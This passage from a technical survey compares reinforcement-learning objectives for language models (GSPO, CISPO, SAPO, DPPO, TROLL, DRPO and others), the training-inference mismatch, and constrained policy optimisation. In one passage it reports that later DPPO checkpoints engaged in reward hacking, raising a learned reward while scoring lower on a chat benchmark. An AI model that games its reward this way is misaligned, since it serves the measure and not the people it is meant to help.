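$$s_i = \left( \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)} \right)^{1/|y_i|} = \exp\left( \frac{1}{|y_i|} \sum_t \log \rho_{i,t} \right)$$

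The ratio $s_i$ is the geometric mean of the token ratios. GSPO sets $w_{i,t} = s_i$ for every token, or zero for every token if it clips the response. The clipping interval is narrow, from 0.9997 to 1.0004, but at the upper limit a 1,000-token response can still become 1.5 times as likely and a 10,000-token response about 55 times as likely.

GSPO's theoretical argument against GRPO is weaker than the word "ill-posed" suggests. An importance weight on a single sample is correct on average, and the batch supplies the averaging over samples. GRPO's ratio does lack the factor for earlier tokens, but GSPO does not restore it. The exact weight for a whole response is $s_i^{|y_i|}$, and GSPO takes its $|y_i|$-th root, which for a 1,000-token response reduces a weight of about 21,000 to 1.01. Zheng and colleagues derive the gradient of GSPO's objective but prove nothing about the return.

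Their experiments are more persuasive. GSPO learned faster than GRPO with the same amount of computation on a fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B, even though only GRPO used routing replay, a stabilising technique. GSPO also clipped about 100 times as many tokens, which Zheng and colleagues take as evidence that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy.

GSPO's results may also be explained by its discarding of whole responses. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the ratio from GSPO's weights but kept the clipping, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. At Zheng and colleagues' settings, nearly all the weights that remain after clipping would be very close to 1 anyway, so the ratio would correct little.

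GRPO also gives every token in a response the same advantage, and a token's ratio measures how far its probability has moved, not its contribution to the answer. This weakens the objection in *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) that a shared ratio obscures which tokens deserve credit. The paper's other objection, that tight clipping may slow learning, is stronger. *HISPO* (2026) proposes a compromise that uses segments of a response as the unit.

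### CISPO: a capped weight that never reaches zero

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the AI company MiniMax, attributes GRPO's failure to develop long reasoning in early runs to clipping. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often open a new line of thought, had low probabilities, so the first update could push their ratios past the limit. MiniMax made 16 rounds of updates on each batch, and a token that stayed beyond the limit after the first round contributed nothing to the other 15. DAPO's higher limit was less effective in this setting.

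CISPO (clipped importance-sampling-weight policy optimisation) caps the weight and leaves the gradient in place. Each token contributes

$$\text{sg}\big[\min(\rho_{i,t},\, 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\big]\, A_i \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t})$$

to the objective. The stop-gradient marker, sg, tells the software to treat the weight as a constant. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, every token still gets a gradient, and the cap only bounds how far the ratio can amplify it. CISPO uses DAPO's token-level averaging, and MiniMax set no effective lower limit on the weight.

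Unlike PPO's clipping, CISPO still pushes up the probability of a good token whose ratio has already reached 5, using the capped weight. The cap limits the strength of each push but not how far the policy can move, and MiniMax says the method abandons the trust region. MiniMax also acknowledges a slight bias in the gradient and offers no theorem. In its main test, on Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched DAPO's AIME 2024 score in half the training steps.

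GSPO and CISPO are based on opposite diagnoses. GSPO discards far more tokens than GRPO, and CISPO discards none, yet both outperformed GRPO in their developers' tests. Those tests used different models and different numbers of updates per batch, so they don't establish which diagnosis is right.

DAPO introduced token-level averaging partly to penalise long bad answers properly. When MiniMax raised the maximum response length from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens, wrong answers lengthened faster than correct ones, and the ends of responses became garbled. MiniMax attributed this to excessive negative gradients on the late tokens, caused partly by token-level averaging, and went back to a mixture of token-level and response-level averaging. It also lowered CISPO's cap and stopped repetitive responses early.

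### SAPO: a smooth gate

Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization*, another paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, identify a weakness in GSPO: a few stray tokens can push the response ratio over the limit and silence every other token. SAPO returns to token ratios but replaces the abrupt cut-off with a gradual one:

$$w_{i,t} = \rho_{i,t}\; \text{sech}^2\!\left( \frac{\tau}{2} (\rho_{i,t} - 1) \right)$$

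The function $\text{sech}^2$ is a bell-shaped curve that equals 1 at a ratio of 1, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how fast it falls. At $\tau = 1$ the curve falls slowly enough that the weight, which is the ratio times the curve, keeps rising until the token's probability has roughly doubled. The weight peaks there at about 1.57 and drops to 0.35 at a ratio of 5.

SAPO uses a temperature of 1 for positive advantages and 1.05 for negative ones. Gao and colleagues wanted negative updates to fade sooner because lowering the probability of one sampled token raises the scores of all the others in the vocabulary, most of which are irrelevant.

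The paper argues by approximation that if the token ratios are close to 1, the average of SAPO's gates over a response differs from a single gate for the whole response by at most $\tau^2/4$ times the variance of the log-ratios. In a sample of more than 100,000 responses, the variance was usually below 0.02, so the difference is usually below 0.005 at $\tau = 1$. In these cases, SAPO behaves much like a smooth GSPO, but it treats tokens individually when a few have outlying ratios. The bound limits the difference between the two gates and does not guarantee that the return improves.

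In tests on a fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B, GSPO and GRPO with routing replay both collapsed early, while SAPO trained for longer and scored higher. The GSPO paper reported stable training from a similar starting model, and Gao and colleagues say they used its settings, so a method's stability in one run may not carry over to another. SAPO was most stable when the temperature for negative advantages was 1.05 and clearly unstable when it was 0.95, although the gates at these two settings differ by only about 1% at a ratio of 0.5 and 5% at a ratio of 2. *Smooth Gate Functions for Soft Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) tried other gate curves and also found performance highly sensitive to temperature.

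### The weights on one example

Suppose a correct answer has 1,000 tokens, 999 with a ratio of 1 and one rare token whose probability has risen. The last column shows a wrong answer of the same length in which one token's probability has tripled, so the update should lower it. These examples use a clipping interval of 0.8 to 1.2 for GRPO and an illustrative cap of 1.28 for CISPO. The weights are shown before averaging.

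| Method | Rare token, ratio 1.25 | Rare token, ratio 1.5 | The other 999 tokens, when the rare one is at 1.5 | Token in wrong answer, ratio 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| DAPO | 1.25 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GSPO | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| CISPO | 1.25 | 1.28 | 1 | 1.28 |
| SAPO | 1.23 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.17 |

A single token with a ratio of 1.5 raises GSPO's ratio to 1.000405, just over the limit, so the whole response contributes no gradient. The last column shows a weakness of ordinary clipping, which sets no upper limit on the weight of a token that has a negative advantage and has become more likely.

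### The same weights, different probabilities

All these ratios require the probabilities with which the model chose its tokens, but the training program usually does not have them. Training systems generate text with one program, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients with another, such as Megatron. The two programs add the same numbers in different orders and round differently, so identical weights give slightly different probabilities, a discrepancy called the training-inference mismatch.

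Let $\mu_{\text{old}}$ be the probability from the generation software and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the probability that the training software computes from the same weights. The exact ratio for a token has two factors:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{\text{old}}} = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}}$$

The first is the usual ratio $\rho$, which measures how far training has moved the policy, and the second is the mismatch. If the program makes only one update per batch, $\rho$ is 1, and GRPO, DAPO, GSPO, CISPO and SAPO all give every token a weight of 1. Training is then nominally on-policy, but the samples come from $\mu$ while the gradient is for $\pi$.

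Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B in this way in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*. Plain GRPO collapsed after 60 steps when training started from a fine-tuned model, and after 105 when it started from the base model. Changing how $\rho$ was clipped could not have prevented either collapse. Before the collapse at step 60, the gap between the two programs' probabilities grew until they differed by more than a factor of two on over 10% of tokens.

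### Correcting for the mismatch

Implementations commonly recompute the old policy's probabilities with the training software. The ratio $\rho$ then starts at exactly 1, so rounding errors don't trigger clipping. But recomputing leaves out the second factor, and *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the extra pass adds about 25% to the compute needed for training.

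Truncated importance sampling puts the missing factor back with a ceiling $C$. In the version that Yao and colleagues proposed for GRPO in 2025, the program multiplies each token's gradient by

$$\min\left( \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}},\, C \right)$$

Suppose the generation software gave a token a probability of 0.02, the training software computes 0.05, and an update has since raised this to 0.055. Then $\rho$ is 1.1, the mismatch is 2.5 and the exact ratio is 2.75. Capping the mismatch at $C = 2$ gives a weight of 2.2. A related method, masked importance sampling, would drop the token. Jiacai Liu and colleagues apply the mask to whole responses, which removes more bias but brings back the very high variance of the product.

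Qi and colleagues compared these corrections on 1,460 maths problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve 20% to 80% of the time, so a sound method should approach 100%. In two training programs, GRPO peaked at 73% and 84% before its accuracy fell. With truncated token weights, it peaked at 82% and 88% and then collapsed too. Only masking whole responses kept training stable, but it learned slowly and stopped at 95%.

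A fixed ceiling also treats confident and uncertain tokens alike. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the mismatch behaves like a shift in a token's log-odds, and that the size of this shift depends much less on the token's probability than the ratio does. A shift of 1 raises a probability of 0.1 to 0.23, a ratio of 2.3, but raises 0.9 to 0.96, a ratio of 1.07. The paper therefore limits the shift, so the ceiling on the ratio tightens as confidence rises. It proves that this bounds the second moment of the weights, the quantity that makes exact correction unstable, while introducing a bias that depends on how much the limit cuts off. The proof covers the gradient estimate, but not whether an update improves the policy. The method had the highest average among those tested on three mixture-of-experts models, though the experiments behind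 DPPO, covered in the next section, suggest that truncation can itself harm stability.

Asynchronous training complicates recomputation because one response may contain tokens from several versions of the policy. The training report *Thomson* (2026) uses the probabilities recorded by the generation software as the denominator, so a single ratio covers both factors. It combines these probabilities with GSPO and DAPO-style unequal clipping limits. Zheng and colleagues had suggested that GSPO would tolerate this substitution because averaging over a response dilutes rounding errors.

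### Replaying the experts

Mixture-of-experts models magnify small numerical differences. If the router scores two experts almost equally, a rounding error can change which one it picks and send the token through different weights. When Ma and colleagues ran the same responses through both programs, about 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens used a different expert in at least one layer.

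Their remedy, rollout routing replay, records which experts the model used during generation and makes the training software use the same ones. The training software still computes how much weight each chosen expert gets, so the router continues to learn. Replay halved the KL divergence between the generation and training software, from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 of a model without experts.

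The next table gives each method's best average on four maths benchmarks with one update per batch, in runs of up to 180 steps:

| Method | From fine-tuned model | Collapse | From base model | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.2 | Step 60 | 61.7 | Step 105 |
| GRPO with truncated weights | 66.2 | Step 105 | 69.2 | None |
| GRPO with rollout routing replay | 71.8 | None | 70.7 | None |

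Adding truncated weights to replay brought no gain, as one would expect if replay had already removed most of the mismatch.

The GSPO paper describes a different kind of routing replay, which records the experts when the training software recomputes the old probabilities. It therefore corrects for routing changes caused by updates but not for differences between the programs, and it has no effect when there is only one update per batch. Zheng and colleagues consider this replay a workaround that uses memory and may restrict the model, and they argue that a response-level ratio makes it unnecessary. Ma and colleagues attribute the problem to the routing and do not change the ratio. Their results partly support both views. With eight updates per batch, GSPO training did not collapse without replay, but adding rollout routing replay raised the score from 66.8 to 69.0.

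The benefit of replay and the slowdown it causes vary between systems. Ma and colleagues measured a slowdown of 3.45%. *Relax* (2026), a paper on a training system, reports a slowdown of 32% on veRL, the framework Ma and colleagues also used, and 1.9% on its own software. In the paper's tests, replay cut the mismatch in log-probabilities by about 38% but did not change the reward curves.

### More precise numbers

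Higher numerical precision reduces the rounding errors. MiniMax traced its mismatch to very large values in the model's output layer and computed that layer with 32-bit numbers. The correlation between the two programs' probabilities rose from about 0.9 to 0.99, and the reward, which had stalled, began to rise. Qi and colleagues note that this fix did not prevent collapse in other projects.

Qi and colleagues attribute the mismatch between the training and inference programs to BF16, the 16-bit number format that most developers use for training. BF16 uses 8 bits for the range of a number and 7 for its precision, so the next number it can represent after 1 is 1.0078. The older FP16 format uses 5 bits for range and 10 for precision, so its next number after 1 is 1.00098. A wide range matters when training a model from scratch, but Qi and colleagues argue that it matters less in reinforcement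 learning, which starts from a model whose values have already settled. Switching both programs to FP16 made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller.

In FP16, runs reached about 99% on the 1,460 problems, and a plain policy gradient with the exact ratio for whole responses beat every correction that ran in BF16. The differences between GRPO, GSPO and the corrections almost disappeared. These experiments suggest that some losses seemed better than others in BF16 partly because they tolerated rounding errors better.

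FP16 also improved training on a 14-billion-parameter model and on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qi and colleagues do not claim that it suits every model, because its narrow range could cause overflow in very large ones. Developers are also under pressure to cut costs by using less precise formats. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes a system for reinforcement learning with 8-bit numbers and lists truncated weights and routing replay among the remedies for the mismatch.

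## Restoring explicit divergence limits for language models

Better numerical precision narrows the gap between the generation and training programs, but every update still moves the policy away from the one that generated the data. PPO's clipping uses only the sampled token's probability ratio, which poorly measures how much the whole distribution has changed. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 go back to limiting the divergence itself. These methods first needed a version of TRPO's theory for text, because the original penalty contains $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is infinite without a discount ($\gamma = 1$).

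### The improvement bound for long responses

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced DPPO (divergence proximal policy optimisation), treats a response as up to $T$ tokens followed by one reward $R(y)$. Let $\mu$ be the rollout policy as the generation software ran it, and $\pi$ the policy in training. The surrogate is

$$L'(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[ R(y) \sum_t (\rho_t - 1) \right]$$

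Subtracting 1 from each ratio makes the surrogate zero when the policy has not changed, and it does not affect the gradient. The true gain equals this surrogate minus an error:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[ R(y) \sum_t (\rho_t - 1)\Big(1 - \prod_{j>t} \rho_j\Big) \right]$$

Each term multiplies a change at one token by a change in the rest of the response. Suppose the total variation distance is at most $D$ in every context. The first factor then has an average size of at most $2D$. The second has an average size of at most $2(T-t)D$, because differences at later tokens add up. Summing over all positions gives

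$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \;\ge\; L'(\pi) - 2\xi T(T-1)\, D^2$$

where $\xi$ is the largest possible reward, ignoring sign.

With 1,000 tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty reaches 1, enough to cancel any possible gain, at a distance of about 0.0007. That distance corresponds to raising a token's probability from 50% to 50.07%. The limit is actually tighter, because moving a share $D$ of the probability in every context can raise the surrogate by at most $TD$. The bound can therefore guarantee an improvement only when $D$ is below 0.0005, and it can never guarantee a gain of more than about 0.125.

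A second bound in the paper has a penalty of $4\xi\bar{D}$, where $\bar{D}$ is the sum of the distances at all tokens of a response, averaged over responses. Its proof replaces the factor for the rest of the response with that factor's maximum, 2, so the penalty no longer grows with $T^2$. If the policy changes equally in every context, this penalty is smaller than the first only when both exceed about $8\xi$, which is more than the reward can change, although the paper describes this form as tighter for long responses. It is more useful when large changes occur only in rare contexts.

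The average form can never guarantee an improvement. The average of $|\rho_t - 1|$ in a context is twice the total variation distance, so the surrogate is at most $2\xi\bar{D}$, which is half the penalty subtracted from it. The average form can only limit how far expected reward falls. For example, if the surrogate is not negative, $\xi$ is 1 and $\bar{D}$ is 0.05, expected reward falls by at most 0.2.

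### Trust Region Masking and its guarantee

*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) derives bounds that grow more slowly with response length. The classical proof adds up total variation distances token by token. The new proof adds up KL divergences and converts the sum with Pinsker's inequality. Because this inequality takes a square root, the estimated shift in contexts at position $t$ grows with $\sqrt{t}$ instead of $t$. If the divergence over a whole response is known to be small, another version of the bound uses that total at every position.

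Their example has 4,096 tokens, rewards between 0 and 1 and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 in any context. The last two rows also assume small totals over the whole response, a KL of 0.01 and a total variation distance of 0.05:

| Bound | Growth with length | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | $T^2$ | 1,677 |
| KL added up to each token | $T^{3/2}$ | 35 |
| KL over the whole response | $T$ | 8.2 |
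| Total variation over the whole response | $T$ | 4.1 |

Li and colleagues' own example does not support their description of the resulting guarantee as "non-vacuous". The error can be as large as 4.1, but expected reward cannot change by more than 1. A smaller divergence would make both these bounds and the classical one informative. The $T^{3/2}$ bound falls below 1 once the KL in every context is under about 0.000003, compared with 0.00000006 for the classical bound. The experiments used a threshold of 0.05, at which the $T^{3/2}$ bound for 4,096 tokens is about 2,600.

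The method drops a whole response from the update if the KL divergence at any of its tokens exceeds the threshold. The theorem requires the divergence to stay below the threshold in every context the policy could reach, so if the method drops a response, the condition has failed and the bound does not apply. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and present this masking as a check on the condition and a way to discard the most unreliable samples. They recommend keeping at least 70% of responses.

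They also prove a bound that does not need the condition, but it subtracts the share of rejected responses from the guaranteed gain. To guarantee any improvement with 30% rejected, the surrogate would have to exceed 0.3 even before the other penalties are subtracted, which would be hard to achieve in one update.

Masking also excludes long responses more often than short ones. If each token has a 0.01% chance of exceeding the threshold, masking keeps about 90% of 1,000-token responses but only 37% of 10,000-token ones. Li and colleagues suggest averaging the deviations over a response to reduce this bias, though this weakens the guarantee.

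The experiments used Qwen3-8B-Base on maths problems. Ordinary clipping led to a wider gap between the generation and training probabilities than no clipping did. With masking, the gap stayed bounded and the AIME 2025 score kept rising. Neither a threshold of 0.1 on the largest divergence nor one of 0.002 on the average divergence worked alone, but the two worked together. The results are encouraging for masking as a heuristic, but they come from a single model.

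### Clipping's bias against rare tokens

The total variation distance in a context is half the average of $|\rho - 1|$ over tokens sampled from the rollout policy. PPO applies its limit to a single-sample estimate of that average, which depends heavily on how likely the sampled token was.

Suppose the probability of a token in a good response rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. Its ratio is 100, so PPO clips it, although only 0.0099 of the probability has moved. If the probability of a token in a bad response falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is 0.808 and PPO does not clip it, although 19 times as much probability has moved.

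The DPPO paper examined which tokens clipping affects. In a GRPO run on Qwen3-4B-Base, the most frequently clipped tokens included digits, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait", "Since" and "Thus". In a run on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, most clipped tokens had probabilities below 0.15. Removing the clip for tokens with probabilities below 0.1 made this model learn considerably faster.

The same experiment tested the two clipping limits separately. Removing only the upper limit for rare tokens, an extreme form of DAPO's change, kept entropy high but hardly sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit made learning much faster at first, but performance then declined as entropy collapsed. Removing both worked best. Loosening the lower limit is therefore risky, as DAPO argued, but keeping it slowed learning.

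### DPPO's mask

DPPO maximises the average of $\sum_t M_t\, \rho_t A_t$, where the mask $M_t$ switches off a token's gradient:

$$M_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } A_t(\rho_t - 1) > 0 \text{ and } D_t > \delta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $D_t$ is the total variation distance or KL divergence between the two policies in that context. The first condition comes from PPO, and the second replaces PPO's test of whether the ratio has left a fixed interval.

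Computing $D_t$ exactly requires the rollout policy's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. For a response of 16,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, storing these probabilities at two bytes each takes about 4.8 GB. A batch of 256 prompts with 16 such responses each would need about 20 TB.

DPPO can approximate the divergence in two ways that take less computation than the exact value. The binary version groups all tokens except the sampled one into a single category, so the total variation distance becomes the change in the sampled token's probability, $|\pi(y_t) - \mu(y_t)|$. The top-K version tracks the 20 most likely tokens and the sampled token individually, and groups the rest. Grouping tokens can only lower the measured divergence or leave it unchanged, so neither approximation exceeds the true value.

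Like PPO, the binary version therefore cannot detect changes among the tokens that were not sampled. The top-K version can detect such changes when they involve likely tokens. In one training run, the 20 most likely tokens held 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps. Even so, the top-K version did no better than the binary one in a test on a 30-billion-parameter model.

The binary rules are easy to compare with PPO's clipping. The table shows how far a token's probability can move before its own gradient stops, at the thresholds that DPPO used in most of its large runs:

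| Old probability | PPO, 0.8 to 1.2 | Total variation, 0.2 | KL, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8–1.2% | 0–21% | 0–7.8% |
| 50% | 40–60% | 30–70% | 35–65% |
| 99% | 79–100% | 79–100% | 92–100% |

At a threshold of 0.2, the total variation version is never stricter than PPO's usual clip, because 20% of a probability cannot exceed 0.2. It even allows the fall from 0.99 to 0.80 that the paper uses to criticise PPO, though the KL version blocks it. Since both versions beat the baselines, the benefit probably came more from loosening the limits on rare tokens than from tightening them on common ones.

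Both thresholds are also far outside the range where the theorem is informative. At a distance of 0.2 and the 16,384-token limit of the largest runs, the penalty is about 21 million. The theory gives a reason to measure divergence instead of ratios, but the thresholds are heuristic. Performance was similar for total variation thresholds from 0.10 to 0.20 and KL thresholds from 0.05 to 0.15, so the thresholds do not need precise tuning.

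Li and colleagues object more generally to masking single tokens, because zeroing a token's gradient leaves the distance between the two policies unchanged and so cannot restore a guarantee that the policies have already violated. Dropping a whole response does not change that distance either.

### What drives collapse

The DPPO paper reuses Qi and colleagues' test of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 solvable maths problems. Each batch contained eight responses to each of 64 questions and was used for four gradient steps. Training ran in BF16 to expose numerical instability.

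DPPO stayed stable and reached nearly perfect scores. A plain policy gradient with exact token ratios and no limit on the policy's movement collapsed. CISPO also collapsed, although ScaleRL, a large 2025 study of training recipes, favoured it. A very small learning rate was therefore not a substitute for limiting the policy's movement.

A method that clipped the ratio also collapsed when it measured the ratio from probabilities recomputed by the training software. Suppose the generation software gave a token a probability of 0.9, the training software computes 0.5 from the same weights, and an update lowers this to 0.45. The recomputed ratio is 0.9, well inside the clipping interval, but the new probability is 0.45 below the one used to generate the token. DPPO collapsed too when the researchers switched it to the recomputed probabilities and changed nothing else. Using the generation software's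 own probabilities also avoids recomputing them.

To find the harmful updates, the researchers started from the unlimited method and added the smallest mask that would stabilise it. The mask blocked an update only if the token came from a response with a negative advantage and its probability had fallen by at least 0.5. Blocking these updates, which made up no more than 0.5% of the total, prevented collapse. The mask did not prevent collapse when the threshold was raised to 0.8 or when the fall was measured from the recomputed probability.

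This is stronger evidence than a correlation because removing these updates changed the outcome, but it comes from one small model. The paper suggests that penalising high-probability tokens damages what the model has learned, but it does not test that explanation.

Capping the ratios at 3 made training collapse sooner, both for the unlimited method and for the one with recomputed probabilities. The paper's tentative explanation is that capping weakens the signal from rare tokens, whose ratios vary most. Earlier studies found that capped weights delayed collapse, but they compared capped weights with no mismatch correction. The findings are compatible if a capped correction is better than none but worse than an uncapped one.

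### Results on larger models

The larger DPPO experiments used about 13,000 maths problems in five setups. Three trained all the weights of an 8- or 30-billion-parameter model, a fourth added rollout routing replay to the 30-billion-parameter base model, and the fifth trained only small added matrices (LoRA). DPPO learned faster than GRPO with DAPO's higher clipping limit and finished with better AIME scores in all five. GRPO collapsed on the 30-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason, and CISPO collapsed on the base model without routing replay. DPPO without replay beat both GRPO and CISPO with replay, and adding replay improved DPPO further.

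All the methods in the large runs, including DPPO, capped the ratio at 5, even though the paper warns about capping. These runs therefore do not test the uncapped objective that did well on the small model.

DPPO also raised the score from a learned reward model faster than GRPO did. On Qwen3-4B, the score after 450 steps was 70 with DPPO and 45 with GRPO. But later checkpoints scored lower on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, even as their reward rose, which the paper attributes to reward hacking. The reported length-controlled win rates, 80.9% for DPPO and 77.1% for GRPO, come from step 150.

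### TROLL's projection

Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, replace clipping with a projection. If the new distribution for a token is too far from the old one, TROLL (trust region optimisation for large language models) substitutes the closest distribution within a KL limit:

$$\log \pi_{\text{proj}} = \frac{\eta \log \pi_{\text{old}} + \log \pi_\theta}{\eta + 1} + \text{constant}$$

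$\eta$ controls how far the projection pulls the new distribution back towards the old one. A short numerical search finds the value of $\eta$ that just satisfies the KL limit. If the old probabilities are (0.5, 0.5), the new ones are (0.9, 0.1) and the limit is 0.05, the projection gives about (0.66, 0.34).

TROLL puts the projected probabilities into the surrogate and computes the gradient through the projection. A token beyond the limit therefore still contributes to learning, whereas PPO would discard its gradient. To save memory, TROLL stores at most 64 likely tokens per position, and five to ten usually cover 99.999% of the probability.

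The projection satisfies the limit exactly for the stored distributions, but the network's raw output, which generates the next batch of text, can still exceed it. TROLL adds a KL penalty that pulls the network towards the projected distribution, so the limit is only soft for the policy that generates text.

Becker and colleagues tested clipping and projection with five training methods. These are the success rates, in per cent, for Qwen3-8B:

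| Method | Held-out DAPO problems, clipping | Held-out DAPO problems, TROLL | Other maths tests, clipping | Other maths tests, TROLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.0 | 69.1 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
| Dr. GRPO | 65.3 | 67.4 | 54.9 | 54.6 |
| PPO | 60.2 | 71.5 | 50.8 | 59.1 |
| GSPO | 0 | 70.6 | 0 | 58.0 |
| REINFORCE++ | 62.6 | 72.8 | 52.0 | 57.8 |

TROLL's gains are larger on problems like those in training. On the other tests, GRPO gained one point and Dr. GRPO's score fell slightly. GSPO's zeros come from a run that diverged, so they are weak evidence of how projection compares with a well-tuned GSPO. On code generation, TROLL improved GRPO by 7 to 18 points across model sizes.

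TROLL projected roughly as many tokens as PPO clipped, so the improvement did not come simply from restraining more tokens. A looser KL limit lowered success rates, while a tighter one only slowed learning. The experiments used models of up to 14 billion parameters but did not include mixture-of-experts models, whose sudden routing changes would be a harder test of the method.

### Variable clipping and smooth penalties

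*BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps PPO's clipping but varies the clipping interval with the token's old probability. For each token, it finds the highest and lowest probability ratios that any distribution within a chosen divergence limit could give. At either extreme, the other tokens keep their relative proportions, which reduces a problem over the entire vocabulary to an equation with one unknown. With a KL limit of 0.1, a token with an old probability of 1% can rise to about 13%, compared with 1.28% under DAPO.

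If BandPO's limit uses total variation, its interval is $1 \pm \delta/\mu(y_t)$, the same as in DPPO's binary version. The KL intervals also match when both methods measure the divergence from old to new. BandPO therefore derives the same clipping limits in a different way and has the same blind spot.

DPPO and BandPO still switch a token's gradient off abruptly. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, replace the switch with a quadratic penalty. Their method, DRPO (divergence regularised policy optimisation), maximises

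$$\rho_t A_t - \frac{|A_t|}{2\delta}\, \mu(y_t)\, (\rho_t - 1)^2$$

for each token. Compared with the plain surrogate, this multiplies the gradient by $1 - |\pi(y_t) - \mu(y_t)|/\delta$ when the update moves the token away from its old probability. With $\delta = 0.2$ and a positive advantage, a token that started at 50% has a multiplier of 0.5 at 60%, zero at 70% and −0.5 at 80%. Beyond the limit, the gradient points back towards it, as with the rollback in Truly PPO.

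The factor $\mu(y_t)$ keeps the penalty from becoming too large for rare tokens. SPO (simple policy optimisation, 2024) uses the same penalty without this factor. For the token whose probability rose from 0.0001 to 0.01, SPO with a range of 0.2 gives a multiplier of −494, while DRPO gives 0.95. According to the DRPO paper, ordinary KL and total variation penalties can also do worse because their gradients depend on the ratio.

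Like rollback, DRPO sets only a soft limit. QUATRO, another trust-region method, applies its constraint to each question separately, so small changes on other questions cannot offset a large change on one. This does not by itself bound the change at a single token.

### How independent is the evidence?

Four of DRPO's six authors also worked on DPPO, so Yao and colleagues' report of better stability and efficiency is not an independent replication. BandPO comes closest to one, because a separate group tested essentially the same limits. The BandPO paper reports consistent gains over GRPO and DAPO's higher clip on 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. TROLL supports the broader idea that a divergence limit can beat a fixed clip, but neither the TROLL nor the DPPO experiments compared the two methods.

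Numerical precision could also explain part of DPPO's advantage, as it did for other methods on the same 1,460 problems. The DPPO paper's stability test used only BF16, so it does not show how much DPPO would still help once the two programs agree closely.

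## Explicit constraints on unwanted behaviour

A trust region limits how far a policy moves in one update, but not what the policy eventually does. If the reward favours driving through a danger zone, a robot can learn to do so over a hundred small updates that all satisfy the KL limit. Keeping the policy close to a reference model helps only if that model already behaves well. To rule out a type of behaviour, a developer needs to measure it and set a limit on that measure.

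### The constrained problem

The usual formulation is the constrained Markov decision process. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, for example 1 if the robot is in a danger zone and 0 otherwise. The expected total cost, $J_C$, has the same form as the expected return $J$, and the developer chooses a threshold $d$:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

There can be several costs, each with its own threshold. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) argues that this form of constraint suits safety requirements because reducing a cost below a certain point usually brings no further useful benefit.

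### Constrained Policy Optimization

CPO (constrained policy optimisation), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds the cost limit to TRPO's update. It estimates the new policy's cost with a surrogate, just as TRPO estimates the return, and treats both as straight lines. With $g$ and $b$ as the gradients of return and cost, and $F$ as TRPO's Fisher matrix, the change in the weights $\Delta$ solves

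$$\max_\Delta\; g^{\!\top}\Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C - d + b^{\!\top}\Delta \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\!\top} F \Delta \le \delta$$

Suppose a policy has two weights and the KL limit allows a step of length 0.2. Raising either weight by one unit adds 1 to the return, but raising the first also adds 10 to the cost, which is currently 24 and must not exceed 25. TRPO would raise both weights by 0.141, which takes the cost to 25.4. CPO raises the first weight by only 0.1, which takes the cost to 25, and the second by 0.173. The return rises by 0.273 with CPO, compared with 0.283 with TRPO.

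If the cost were 28, the first weight would have to fall by 0.3 to meet the threshold, which is more than the KL limit allows. No update then satisfies both limits, so CPO takes a recovery step that ignores the reward and reduces the cost as fast as possible. This step lowers the first weight by 0.2, and the cost falls to 26. After either kind of step, a line search checks the result against the sampled data.

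The theory bounds how far an exact solution of CPO's update, before the straight-line approximations, can exceed the threshold:

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\le\; d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon_C$ is the new policy's largest absolute expected cost advantage in any state. The excess has the same form as the loss of return permitted under an average KL limit and is just as uninformative at TRPO's usual settings.

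In the experiments, simulated robots had to run in a circle without leaving a safe area, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the threshold, while a Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot it during training. Most of these runs added a margin of safety by limiting a stricter cost, which included a learned prediction of whether the robot would soon enter an unsafe state.

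### A multiplier that follows the violations

The Lagrangian method turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$, called the multiplier:

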